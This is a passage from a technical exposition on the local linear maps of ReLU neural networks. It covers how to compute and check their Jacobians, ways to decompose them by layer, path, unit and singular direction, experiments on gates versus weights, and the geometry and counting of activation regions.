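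Computing the whole matrix takes one backward pass per output or one forward-mode pass per input coordinate, and each pass takes roughly as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input numbers needs 1,000 backward passes or 150,528 forward-mode passes, so Armenta computes the matrix with one backward pass per class. Forward mode takes less computation when a network has few inputs and many outputs.

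Some applications need the derivatives of every hidden unit as well as those of the outputs. Jaakkola's slides, *Interpretability and functional transparency*, reproduce a page describing how Guang-He Lee and colleagues compute them. Lee and colleagues record the masks at $x$ and build a second network $g$ with the same weights, but keep those masks fixed for every input. Because $g$ is affine everywhere, subtracting its response to the zero vector from its response to a one-hot vector (a single 1, the rest zeros) gives one column of derivatives for all units. With $D$ input coordinates, $D + 1$ forward passes are enough, and they can run in parallel.

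The masks have to stay fixed. In the worked network, $g(0, 0, 0) = (-1, -1)$, which is $b_x$, and $g(1, 0, 0) = (0, 1)$. The difference is $(1, 2)$, the first column of $A_x$. The original network has different masks at these two inputs and outputs $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, which differ by $(2, 1)$.

For high-dimensional inputs, even $D + 1$ parallel passes can exceed the available memory. Lee and colleagues needed only the sum of the squared derivatives, so they sampled a coordinate at random and multiplied its contribution by $D$. The same method can estimate the sum of the squared entries of $A_x$. In the worked network, the squared lengths of the columns are 5, 0 and 5, so the estimate from one coordinate is 15, 0 or 15. The average estimate is 10, which is the correct total, although no single draw gives 10.

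### Singular vectors without the matrix

A classifier with ten logits has a local matrix with only ten rows, so a standard SVD routine can decompose it quickly. A denoiser for 256×256 greyscale images has 65,536 inputs and as many outputs, so each image's local matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes in single precision. The leading singular vectors can still be computed, because finding them requires only products with $A_x$ and its transpose.

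The simplest method is power iteration. Start with a random input direction $v$ of length 1. A forward-mode pass gives $A_x v$, and a backward pass started from that result gives $A_x^{\mathsf T} A_x v$. Rescale this to length 1 and repeat. If the starting direction is $v = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \cdots$ in terms of the right singular vectors, then after $k$ rounds it is proportional to

$$c_1 \sigma_1^{2k} v_1 + c_2 \sigma_2^{2k} v_2 + \cdots,$$

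so the direction with the largest gain takes over. The length of $A_x v$ is then an estimate of $\sigma_1$, and $A_x v$ divided by its length is an estimate of $u_1$. In the worked network, a single round starting from $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(1, 2)$ and then $(5, 0, 5)$, which is already the right direction because only one singular value is positive.

Convergence depends on the gap between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If $\sigma_2 = 0.9\,\sigma_1$, each round multiplies the relative weight of $v_2$ by 0.81, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes about 22 rounds. If the two singular values are equal, the iteration converges to some mixture of $v_1$ and $v_2$. No method can identify a unique $v_1$ in that case, because only the plane spanned by the two vectors is well defined. An unfinished run always underestimates $\sigma_1$, because no unit vector has a larger gain.

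The same iteration can find several singular vectors if it updates several directions at once and makes them perpendicular again after each round. The Lanczos algorithm and randomized SVD are faster and use the same two kinds of product. Software without forward-mode differentiation can compute $A_x v$ as $g(v) - g(0)$, where $g$ is the network with its masks frozen at $x$.

### Checking the result

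As a check on the computed matrix, $A_x x + b_x$ must equal the network's output up to rounding error. The local bias $b_x$ has to be calculated separately, because if it came from subtracting $A_x x$ from the output, any matrix would pass. One way is to evaluate the frozen network at zero. Another is to multiply each bias in the network by the derivative of the output with respect to it and sum the products. For the first output of the worked network, the derivatives with respect to $b_1$ are $(1, 1, 0)$, and their dot product with $b_1 = (0, -1, 0)$ is $-1$. The biases of the other layers contribute nothing, so the first entry of $b_x$ is $-1$.

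Single precision carries about seven significant digits, and long sums lose some of them. Repeating the calculation in double precision shrinks a rounding error by many orders of magnitude but leaves a discrepancy caused by a mistake, such as a forgotten bias, unchanged.

A wrong matrix can still reproduce the output at one input, so it helps to also check that $f(x + \delta) - f(x)$ matches $A_x\delta$ for a few small random $\delta$. As long as the masks at $x + \delta$ match those at $x$, $\delta$ can be large enough that rounding error doesn't obscure the difference. If the computation is matrix-free, another useful check is that $u^{\mathsf T}(A_x v)$ equals $(A_x^{\mathsf T}u)^{\mathsf T} v$ for random $u$ and $v$. The two numbers usually differ if the forward and backward passes used different masks.

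Batch normalization must be in evaluation mode, and dropout, which deletes random units during training, must be off. For example, if a fully connected layer is normalized in training mode with a batch of one, the batch mean equals the pre-activation, so the normalized value and its derivative are zero for every image.

When a pre-activation is exactly zero, software has to assign the ReLU a slope. PyTorch uses 0. The resulting matrix can be wrong even where the network as a whole has a derivative. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope at $x = 0$ is 1, but the convention of slope 0 gives 0 and the convention of slope 1 gives 2. A network that outputs $x$ without hidden units gives the correct 1. Armenta notes that two networks that compute the same function everywhere can therefore have different matrices at such an input.

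Pre-activations can be exactly zero on real data. For example, a convolution without a bias gives exactly zero on a patch of black pixels if black has the value 0. Counting the zero pre-activations reveals the problem, and recomputing the matrix after a tiny random change to the input shows whether it matters. Rounding can also give a pre-activation very close to zero different signs on two computers. The unit's activation is tiny either way, so the output barely changes and the output check passes on both computers, even though their matrices can differ a lot.

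### Layer by layer

The chain of masked products can be cut at any hidden layer $\ell$:

$$A_x = \underbrace{W_L D_{L-1} \cdots W_{\ell+1}}_{\text{from layer } \ell \text{ to the output}} \; D_\ell \; \underbrace{W_\ell D_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1 W_1}_{\text{from the input to layer } \ell}.$$

This form helps find the layer where an input direction is mapped to zero. Two directions in the null space of the worked network's $A_x$ become zero at different layers. For $(1, 1, -1)$, the first weight matrix gives $(0, 0, -2)$, and the mask $D_1$ removes the only nonzero entry. The direction $(0, 1, 0)$ affects two active units in the first hidden layer and reaches the second hidden layer as $(0, -3)$, where $D_2$ removes the only nonzero entry.

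The chain also gives a quick upper bound on the largest singular value, because the largest singular value of a product can't exceed the product of the factors' largest singular values. For the three weight matrices of the worked network, these are about 2, 2.5 and 2.3, so the bound is 11.5. Deleting the inactive units before computing these values lowers the bound to $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. Both bounds exceed the true value, $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, because the input that one layer amplifies most need not come out in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

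A mask has no effect when every unit in its layer is active. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a paper on how ReLU networks learn, describes a trained network with two hidden layers in which every first-layer unit was active for every data point. On that data, $D_1$ is the identity, so $W_2 W_1$ acts as a single matrix and only the second hidden layer's mask changes between inputs.

### Path by path

Multiplying out the matrix product entry by entry gives a sum over paths. A path starts at an input coordinate, goes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Its value $v_p$ is the product of the weights along it. Its activity $a_p(x)$ is the product of the mask entries, so it is 1 if all the units on the path are active and 0 otherwise. Then

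$$(A_x)_{ij} = \sum_{p \,:\, j \to i} a_p(x)\, v_p,$$

where the sum runs over all paths from input $j$ to output $i$.

In the worked network, six paths run from the second input to the first output, and two of them are active at $x$. One goes through the first unit of each hidden layer, with value $(-1)(1)(1) = -1$. The other goes through the second unit of the first layer, with value $(1)(1)(1) = 1$. Their sum is the corresponding entry of $A_x$, $-1 + 1 = 0$, so the second input has no local effect on this output. Counting the active paths or drawing the active part of the network would not reveal this cancellation. If the second unit of the second hidden layer became active, two more paths would contribute $-1$ and $-2$, and the entry would be $-3$.

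Realistic networks have too many paths to list. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 128 units and one output has about 210 billion. It has only about 150,000 weights, so the path values are far from independent, and changing one weight changes many of them. Forward and backward passes compute the sums over paths without listing them. The path form is mainly useful for theory, because it separates the $a_p$, which depend on the input, from the $v_p$, which are the same for every input.

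### Unit by unit

With one hidden layer, $A_x = W_2 D_1 W_1$ is a sum with one term for each active unit. The term for unit $k$ is its column of outgoing weights, $c_k$, times its row of incoming weights, $r_k^{\mathsf T}$. This product has rank one because all its rows are multiples of $r_k^{\mathsf T}$.

In a deep network the same sum works for any chosen hidden layer. The row $r_k^{\mathsf T}$ is now row $k$ of the product from the input to that layer, which collects the effective input weights of the unit at $x$. The column $c_k$ is column $k$ of the product from that layer to the output. For the first hidden layer of the worked network,

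$$A_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two units affect the outputs in the same way, and their responses to the second input cancel. The decomposition at the second hidden layer has one term, $(1, 2)^{\mathsf T}(1, 0, 1)$, because only one unit there is active.

This decomposition describes what happens at a wall. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, show that if two neighbouring regions differ only in the state of one unit, their Jacobians differ by a matrix of rank one, $c\,r^{\mathsf T}$. The two matrices on either side of the wall at $(1, 1, 0.5)$ are an example:

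$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Continuity alone implies that the difference has rank at most one. The two affine maps agree on the wall, so the difference of their matrices sends every direction within the wall to zero. It therefore acts only on the component of a vector perpendicular to the wall, which is the component along $r$.

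Each unit's term correctly describes its share of the present matrix, but it doesn't reliably predict what the network would do without the unit, because deleting a unit can change which later units are active. At $x = (2, 1, 1)$, setting the activation of the second first-layer unit to zero changes the pre-activations of the next layer from $(2, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, which activates that layer's second unit. The new local matrix has rows $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, whereas subtracting the deleted unit's term from $A_x$ would give $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(2, -2, 0)$. This problem doesn't arise when a unit switches at a wall, because its activation is zero there and the inputs to later layers don't jump.

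### Singular direction by singular direction

The SVD also writes $A_x$ as a sum of rank-one terms, $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$. For the worked network there is just one:

$$A_x = \sqrt{10} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network responds to equal changes in the first and third inputs with a gain of $\sqrt{10}$, and the second output changes twice as much as the first.

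Unlike the unit terms, the singular terms can't cancel, because their input directions are perpendicular and so are their output directions. Each of the two first-layer unit terms above has a largest gain of $\sqrt{10}$ on its own, and their sum has the same largest gain because they partly oppose each other. The size of a unit's term is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Dropping the terms with the smallest singular values gives the best lower-rank approximation of $A_x$. The SVD is therefore the right tool for studying sensitivity and how many directions matter, though it doesn't determine how small a singular value must be before one ignores it.

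The SVD contains no information about how the network produces the matrix. A singular direction generally mixes many units and paths, and networks with quite different weights can share the same singular direction. The unit and layer forms are more useful for tracing an effect to a part of the network.

### How much of the performance lies in the gates?

The path form separates the masks from the weights on paper. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, turned this into an experiment. They call the mask entries gates and consider bias-free networks with one output. The output is then

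$$f(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\, v_p, \qquad \phi_p(x) = x_{s(p)}\, a_p(x),$$

where $s(p)$ is the input coordinate at which path $p$ starts. The numbers $\phi_p(x)$ are the neural path features of $x$. They contain the input and the gates, while the $v_p$ contain the weights. In an ordinary network, however, the same weights determine both.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separate the role of the gates from that of the weights by using two networks with the same architecture. The first is a ReLU network that supplies only the gates. The second has its own weights and multiplies each of its pre-activations by the corresponding gate from the first. They freeze the first network and train the second from random weights. If most of what an ordinary network learns is in its gates, the second network should reach nearly the original accuracy with gates from a trained network, but not with gates from a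 random one.

They ran this test on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using two standard training algorithms, SGD and Adam. One of the convolutional networks has a global pooling layer near the end, which averages each feature map over the whole image. The accuracies below are percentages on test images, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the gain in accuracy from random gates to learnt gates, as a share of the gain from random gates to the ordinary network.

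| Network, data, training | Random gates | Learnt gates | Ordinary ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.9 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.9 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 86% |
| With global pooling, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.4 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 97% |
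| With global pooling, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. This fits the last two rows well but is too strong for the convolutional network trained with SGD, where learnt gates close only half of the gap. Training only the weights, with random gates, already gets a network most of the way to full performance. The learnt gates also come from trained weights, so the experiment shows that many different sets of weights will do once the gates are good, not that weights are unimportant. The new weights generally produce different local matrices from the old ones, even though the masks are the same.

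Gates taken from the global-pooling network after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) supported an accuracy of 72%, and this rose steadily with gates from later epochs, to about 79% after 60. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tracked activation patterns in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. They report that changes in the patterns died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights. The two findings are compatible if the late pattern changes are few but useful. However, they used no learning-rate schedule, and the usual practice of shrinking the training steps over time would make the weight changes die down sooner.

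*Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) later repeated the test on much stronger networks. On CIFAR-10, retrained weights with learnt gates reached 93.5% accuracy for VGG-16, against 93.6% for the ordinary network, and 93.8% for ResNet-110, against 94.0%. When the network that holds the weights received a constant input of ones instead of the image, so that the image could influence the output only through the gates, accuracy was 93.4% for VGG-16 and 93.9% for ResNet-110. When the masks were also applied to the layers in shuffled order, accuracy was 93.5% for both.

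The constant-input result implies that, with strict on/off gates, a network can classify well while its local matrix is zero at almost every image. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) specifies such gates whenever the gating network is frozen. With a constant input, all images that share an activation pattern then produce the same output. The output changes only by jumping at the boundaries between regions, so all the information is in which region the image belongs to. An ordinary ReLU network's output can't jump, because a unit's activation is zero when it switches. Its local matrix therefore does not vanish in this way, but the matrix at one input still leaves out whatever the network encodes in its choice of region.

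The insensitivity to shuffling has a theoretical explanation, but only for very wide networks. With fixed gates and suitable random starting weights, training such a network amounts to predicting from similarities between inputs. The similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is their dot product times the number of paths from one input coordinate that are active for both. In a fully connected network, that number is the product over the layers of the number of units active for both inputs, which doesn't depend on the order of the layers. For example, $(0.5, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$ share one active unit in each hidden layer of the worked network, so one path from each input coordinate to each output is active for both.

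The role of the gates can be stated exactly in a simpler setting. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) fix all the weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random values and train only the hidden biases. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit's bias is the unit's outgoing weight if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Each input therefore affects training only through its activation pattern, and two inputs with the same pattern produce the same update, however far apart they are. They also show that in a network with $m$ units, the number of units that switch on or off at a given input over a fixed training time grows no faster than $\sqrt m$. Only a small fraction of the gates therefore change in a very wide network of this kind, so the benefit from learnt gates in the experiments above must come from using networks of ordinary width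 or from training the weights as well.

Accuracy also depends on how complicated the gates are. If the gating network has no ReLUs of its own, each gate depends on a single affine function of the image, so the boundary between on and off is a hyperplane in input space. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that VGG-16's accuracy then drops from 93.6% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.4% to 61.5% on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes. With these simpler gates, a path is active exactly where all the gates along it are on. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argue that training moves these active regions to parts of the input space where the target function is smooth. They hypothesize that ordinary ReLU networks do something similar.

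## How far from an input does its matrix hold, and what changes beyond?

The local matrix and local bias at $x$ also give the network's exact output at other inputs, as long as no unit switches on or off between $x$ and those inputs. These inputs form a region with flat sides, and the weights and masks at $x$ determine where those sides are.

### One inequality per unit

With the masks held at their values for $x$, every unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input. For unit $k$, write it as $r_k^{\mathsf T} x' + \beta_k$, where $r_k$ is the unit's gradient at $x$. An active unit contributes the inequality $r_k^{\mathsf T} x' + \beta_k > 0$, and an inactive one contributes the same inequality with $<$. For the worked network at $x = (2, 1, 1)$, the first hidden layer gives

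$$x_1 - x_2 > 0, \qquad x_2 + x_3 - 1 > 0, \qquad x_3 - x_1 < 0,$$

and the second gives

$$x_1 + x_3 - 1 > 0, \qquad x_1 - 3x_2 - 2x_3 + 2 < 0.$$

An input has the same activation pattern as $x$ exactly when it satisfies all five inequalities. The test can use masks frozen at $x$ because any input that satisfies the first three inequalities has the same first mask as $x$, so the second-layer formulas are also correct for that input. The same argument, applied layer by layer, works for any number of layers.

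Each inequality restricts the activation region to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is a convex polytope, possibly an unbounded one. Because it is convex, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two images share an activation pattern, every blend of the two also shares it, and the network applies the same matrix to all of them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove convexity layer by layer in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and note that the proof works for any piecewise linear activation function.

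Not every inequality forms a side of the region. In the example, the fourth is the sum of the first two, and the second follows from the first and the fifth. The other three planes meet at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is the tip of the region, an infinite three-sided cone. In a larger network, one can find the true sides by solving a linear program for each unit, as in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026). The paper also proves that in a fully connected network with $d$ inputs, the average region has at most $2d$ sides, whatever the width and depth, for all weights except a set of measure zero. For 784-pixel images, the average is at most 1,568 sides, even if the network has a million units. In the paper's experiments, regions that contained training data tended to have more than $2d$ sides.

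### Why the walls of deeper units bend

The wall of a first-layer unit is a complete hyperplane. A deeper unit's pre-activation has a different formula for each on/off pattern of the units below it, so its wall changes direction wherever one of those units switches.

In the worked network, the second unit of the second hidden layer has the wall $x_1 - 3x_2 - 2x_3 + 2 = 0$ in the region around $x$. When $x_3$ exceeds $x_1$, the third first-layer unit becomes active and adds $x_3 - x_1$ to the second-layer unit's pre-activation, so the wall becomes $3x_2 + x_3 = 2$. The two planes meet where $x_1 = x_3$, so the wall bends there but stays continuous.

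A bent wall can cut more regions than a hyperplane could. Gaines and Bi draw a network with two inputs and three first-layer units, whose lines divide the plane into 7 regions. The wall of a single second-layer unit forms a closed ring of six segments and cuts six of those regions in two, bringing the total to 13. A fourth straight line would have brought it to at most 11. A bent wall can also consist of disconnected parts.

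### Activation regions and linear regions

Crossing a wall between activation regions does not always change the local matrix or local bias. In the worked network, the third first-layer unit is active at $(2, 1, 3)$ but inactive at $(2, 1, 1)$, so the two inputs are in different activation regions. But that unit feeds only the second unit of the next layer, which is inactive at both inputs. The local matrix and local bias are therefore the same, and the two activation regions belong to one linear region.

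Hanin and Rolnick complain that much of the literature treats the two kinds of region as the same. There are at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and for typical weights the two counts are close because most activation regions have different matrices. The exception here comes from a weight that is exactly zero. A more common cause is a layer with no active units, since switches in earlier layers then don't affect the output.

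Linear regions needn't be convex. A small ReLU network can compute $\max(0, \min(x_1, x_2))$, which is zero outside the positive quadrant. Those three quarters of the plane form a single linear region, but the segment between two of its points, $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, passes through the positive quadrant.

### The distance to the nearest wall

The distance from a point to a hyperplane is the size of the affine function at the point divided by the length of its gradient. The distance from $x$ to the nearest wall is therefore

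$$\rho(x) = \min_k \frac{|z_k(x)|}{|r_k|},$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the pre-activation of unit $k$. A unit with zero gradient can't switch within the region, so the minimum leaves it out. In the worked network, each of the three first-layer units gives $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The second hidden layer gives $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for its first unit and $1/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.27$ for its second. The matrix $A_x$ is therefore exact for every step shorter than 0.27.

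This minimum is exact even though the formulas for deeper units assume fixed masks. Inside the ball of radius $\rho(x)$ all the inequalities hold, so no unit has switched. The larger values are less reliable. By the time the input has moved 1.41, other units may have switched, and the plane at that distance may no longer be a boundary. In the example, that plane isn't a side of the region.

An input can be far from a unit's wall even when the unit's pre-activation is small. Doubling the unit's weights and bias doubles its pre-activation and gradient without moving the wall. Computing $\rho(x)$ therefore requires the gradients of all the hidden units, which the frozen-mask passes of Lee and colleagues compute together. Max-pooling adds further inequalities, which compare the largest entry in each window with the others.

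The formula adapts to other ways of measuring a step. If each input coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$, a pre-activation can change by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $r_k$. For the second unit of the second hidden layer, that sum is $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$, so the matrix holds for $\varepsilon < 1/6$.

Along one chosen direction, the matrix usually holds beyond the distance to the nearest region boundary. In the worked network, the second input's column of $A_x$ is zero, and the output stays at $(2, 5)$ as that input varies from $2/3$ to $2$ with the others fixed. Below $2/3$, the output changes with that input, reaching $(2.5, 4.5)$ at $0.5$.

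### Crossing a wall

The shortest way out of the region is along $(1, -3, -2)$, the gradient of the unit with the nearest wall. One fourteenth of this vector takes the input to the wall. On the far side, the unit is active and the local matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

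The matrix changes by the unit's column of outgoing weights times its gradient, the rank-one form that Abad and colleagues derive. The local bias changes from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, -3)$. The two changes cancel on the wall, so both maps give about $(1.93, 4.86)$ at the crossing point and the output doesn't jump. Past the wall, the old map is wrong by $(1, -1)$ times the unit's new activation, which grows from zero in proportion to the distance travelled beyond the wall.

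The rank rises from 1 to 2 at this wall. Before the crossing, the outputs could only move together along $(1, 2)$, but after it they can move independently. The null space shrinks from a plane to the line through $(1, 1, -1)$. The largest singular value rises from 3.16 to 5.70, so a sensitivity estimate made at $x$ can be wrong a short distance away. A rank-one change can also lower the rank by one or leave it unchanged, as it did at the wall near $(1, 1, 0.5)$. If the input passes through a point where two walls cross, two units switch at once and the change can have rank two.

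For a step that crosses several walls, the change in output is the sum of the changes in each region:

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) = \Bigl(\sum_j t_j A_j\Bigr)\delta,$$

where $t_j$ is the fraction of the step that lies in region $j$ and $A_j$ is that region's matrix. So an average matrix is still exact for a long step, but it depends on where the step goes. Take $\delta = \tfrac17(1, -3, -2)$, which spends half its length on each side of the wall. The average matrix gives a change of about $(0.86, -1.29)$, which is correct. $A_x$ alone gives $(-0.14, -0.29)$, with the wrong sign for the first output.

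### How many regions could there be?

A network with $N$ hidden units has $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, but most of them correspond to no input at all. With one hidden layer of $m$ units and $n$ inputs, the walls are $m$ hyperplanes, and if these are in general position (no two parallel, and no more meeting at a point than necessary) the number of regions is exactly

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}.$$

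For eight units and two inputs this is $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$, far below $2^8 = 256$. Drawing the lines one at a time gives the same number. The $k$-th line crosses the $k - 1$ lines already there, so it passes through $k$ regions and cuts each in two, which adds $k$ regions. Starting from one region, the total is $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 37$.

Arranging the same eight units in two layers of four can produce more regions. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so it folds that interval in half. Four first-layer units, two for each input, can fold both inputs this way, which lays four unit squares on top of one another. The boundary lines of the second-layer units in the folded square then appear in all four original squares, mirrored in some of them. Four lines can cut a square into 11 pieces, so the network can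 have at least 44 regions.

The lower bound that Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 generalizes this construction. For $L - 1$ hidden layers whose widths $n_\ell$ are at least the number of inputs $n_0$, some choice of weights gives at least

$$\left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-2} \left\lfloor \frac{n_\ell}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{n_0}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_{L-1}}{j}$$

regions, where the half-brackets round down. The difference between 44 and 37 is modest, but each further layer of four multiplies the bound by four. Five such layers can give at least 2,816 regions, compared with 211 for twenty units in one layer. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, list several upper bounds on the count. For two layers of four and two inputs, the tighter ones allow at most $11 \times 11 = 121$.

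### How many are there in practice?

Folding needs carefully coordinated weights, and random weights don't have that coordination. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for random weights and biases, under conditions on the gradients and the biases, the average number of regions per unit volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

$$\frac{(T N)^{n}}{n!},$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units, $n \le N$ is the number of inputs, and $T$ is a constant that depends on how large the gradients are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth appears only through $T$.

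In the simplest case, a network with one scalar input, a region ends where some unit switches on or off. Having many regions therefore requires units whose pre-activations cross zero many times as the input increases. Repeated crossings require either large swings in the pre-activation, and therefore large gradients, or small swings around zero, which require a bias of just the right value. Standard random initialization makes both unlikely.

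The theorem does not guarantee that $T$ stays moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested this experimentally. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near $N^2/2$ and changed little. They then tried to increase the count by training a network with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The prediction for 96 units is $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, and training raised the count by no more than a small constant factor.

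Gaines and Bi trained small networks to classify points from three clusters and enumerated every region. The table compares their average region counts for hidden layers of 16 units with the number that the one-layer formula gives for the same total number of units.

| Hidden layers of 16 | Regions counted, 4 inputs | All units in one layer, 4 inputs | Regions counted, 5 inputs | All units in one layer, 5 inputs |
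|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1,780,000 | 1,925,357 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 |

With four inputs, the trained deep networks have almost exactly as many regions as a single wide layer would. With five inputs and four layers, they have considerably fewer, so the exponential gain from depth doesn't appear in either case.

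One reason training doesn't find the folded solutions is that the number of regions has no useful gradient, since most small changes to the weights leave it unchanged. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2025) restricts the weights so that each layer folds an interval in two. While this restriction is in place, a network with $d$ layers of four units keeps exactly $2^d$ regions throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, its errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary networks of the same size. The extra regions can therefore be valuable, at least when the target function suits the construction.

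The number of regions can also fall during training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, repeated the memorization experiment with three layers of 32 units and counted the regions inside a square. All the networks started with about 1,150. After 10,000 epochs, the count was 3,929 for 500 random points, 1,502 for 2,000 points and 68 for 10,000 points. They interpret this as a network using less of its capacity when the task becomes more complex. A simpler explanation may be that training failed, since the network trained on 10,000 points had no useful decision boundary. Switching the optimizer from Adam to SGD raised the final count for 5,000 points from 452 to 962.

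A network with more linear regions does not reliably predict better. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions in planes through three images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1%. The same encoder trained with triplet loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away, had 41,413 regions and an accuracy of 82.0%.

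All of these counts come from small networks, low-dimensional inputs or two-dimensional slices, because full enumeration quickly becomes infeasible. Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions for a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is computationally hard in general, even with one hidden layer, so better software won't remove the difficulty entirely. The one-layer formula doesn't contradict their result, because it applies only to hyperplanes in general position.

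### Do neighbouring regions have similar matrices?

A large number of regions would matter less if their matrices were nearly the same. Crossing a wall changes the matrix by $c\,r^{\mathsf T}$. The size of this change, measured as the root of the sum of squared entries, is $|c|\,|r|$, the length of the unit's outgoing column times the length of its gradient. At the wall in the worked network this is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt{14} \approx 5.3$, which is larger than the size of $A_x$ (3.2). A network with five hidden units is an extreme case, since each unit contributes a large share of the function. In a wide network one unit usually contributes a small share, but moving from one image to another can cross many walls, and the changes may add up or cancel.

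The distance to a unit's wall is $|z|/|r|$, so a longer gradient $r$ brings the wall closer. It also makes the change at the wall larger, so crossing a nearby wall can still change the matrix substantially.

According to Plate and colleagues, Gamba and colleagues (2022) found that many regions in trained networks are locally redundant, with affine functions similar to those around them. The number of regions then overstates how nonlinear the network is. Plate and colleagues' method exploits this redundancy. It shifts the biases of units that are almost always on or almost always off so that they stop switching, merges units that behave almost identically, and adjusts later biases to compensate. On a small random network with two inputs, the method cut the number of regions from 107 to 44, and the outputs still matched the original with an $R^2$ of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect match). On trained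 networks that stand in for chemical processes in a larger optimization problem, the reduction cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

This shows that many regions contribute little to the output. It is weaker evidence that their matrices are similar, because even a very different matrix can change the output only slightly within a very narrow region. This distinction matters when interpreting the matrix at one input.

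In *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks Through a Linear Lens*, Ye (2025) examines how training affects the similarity between the matrices of different images. Ye trained a bias-free network on MNIST and computed the local matrix of its hidden layers for 1,000 test images, before and after training. Ye then plotted the matrices with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. Before training, the matrices for the digits 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together. Afterwards, most digits had their own compact cluster, though the 1s remained split into groups that Ye attributes to different handwriting styles.

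Ye concludes that matrices converge within a class and diverge between classes. The plots are suggestive, but t-SNE distorts distances, particularly between clusters, and Ye didn't measure the distances between the matrices. Some digits, such as 0 and 6, were already partly separate before training, presumably because similar images activate similar units even when the weights are random. To establish how much training adds, one would need to compare the actual distances and account for how similar the images are.

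### Regions that extend to infinity

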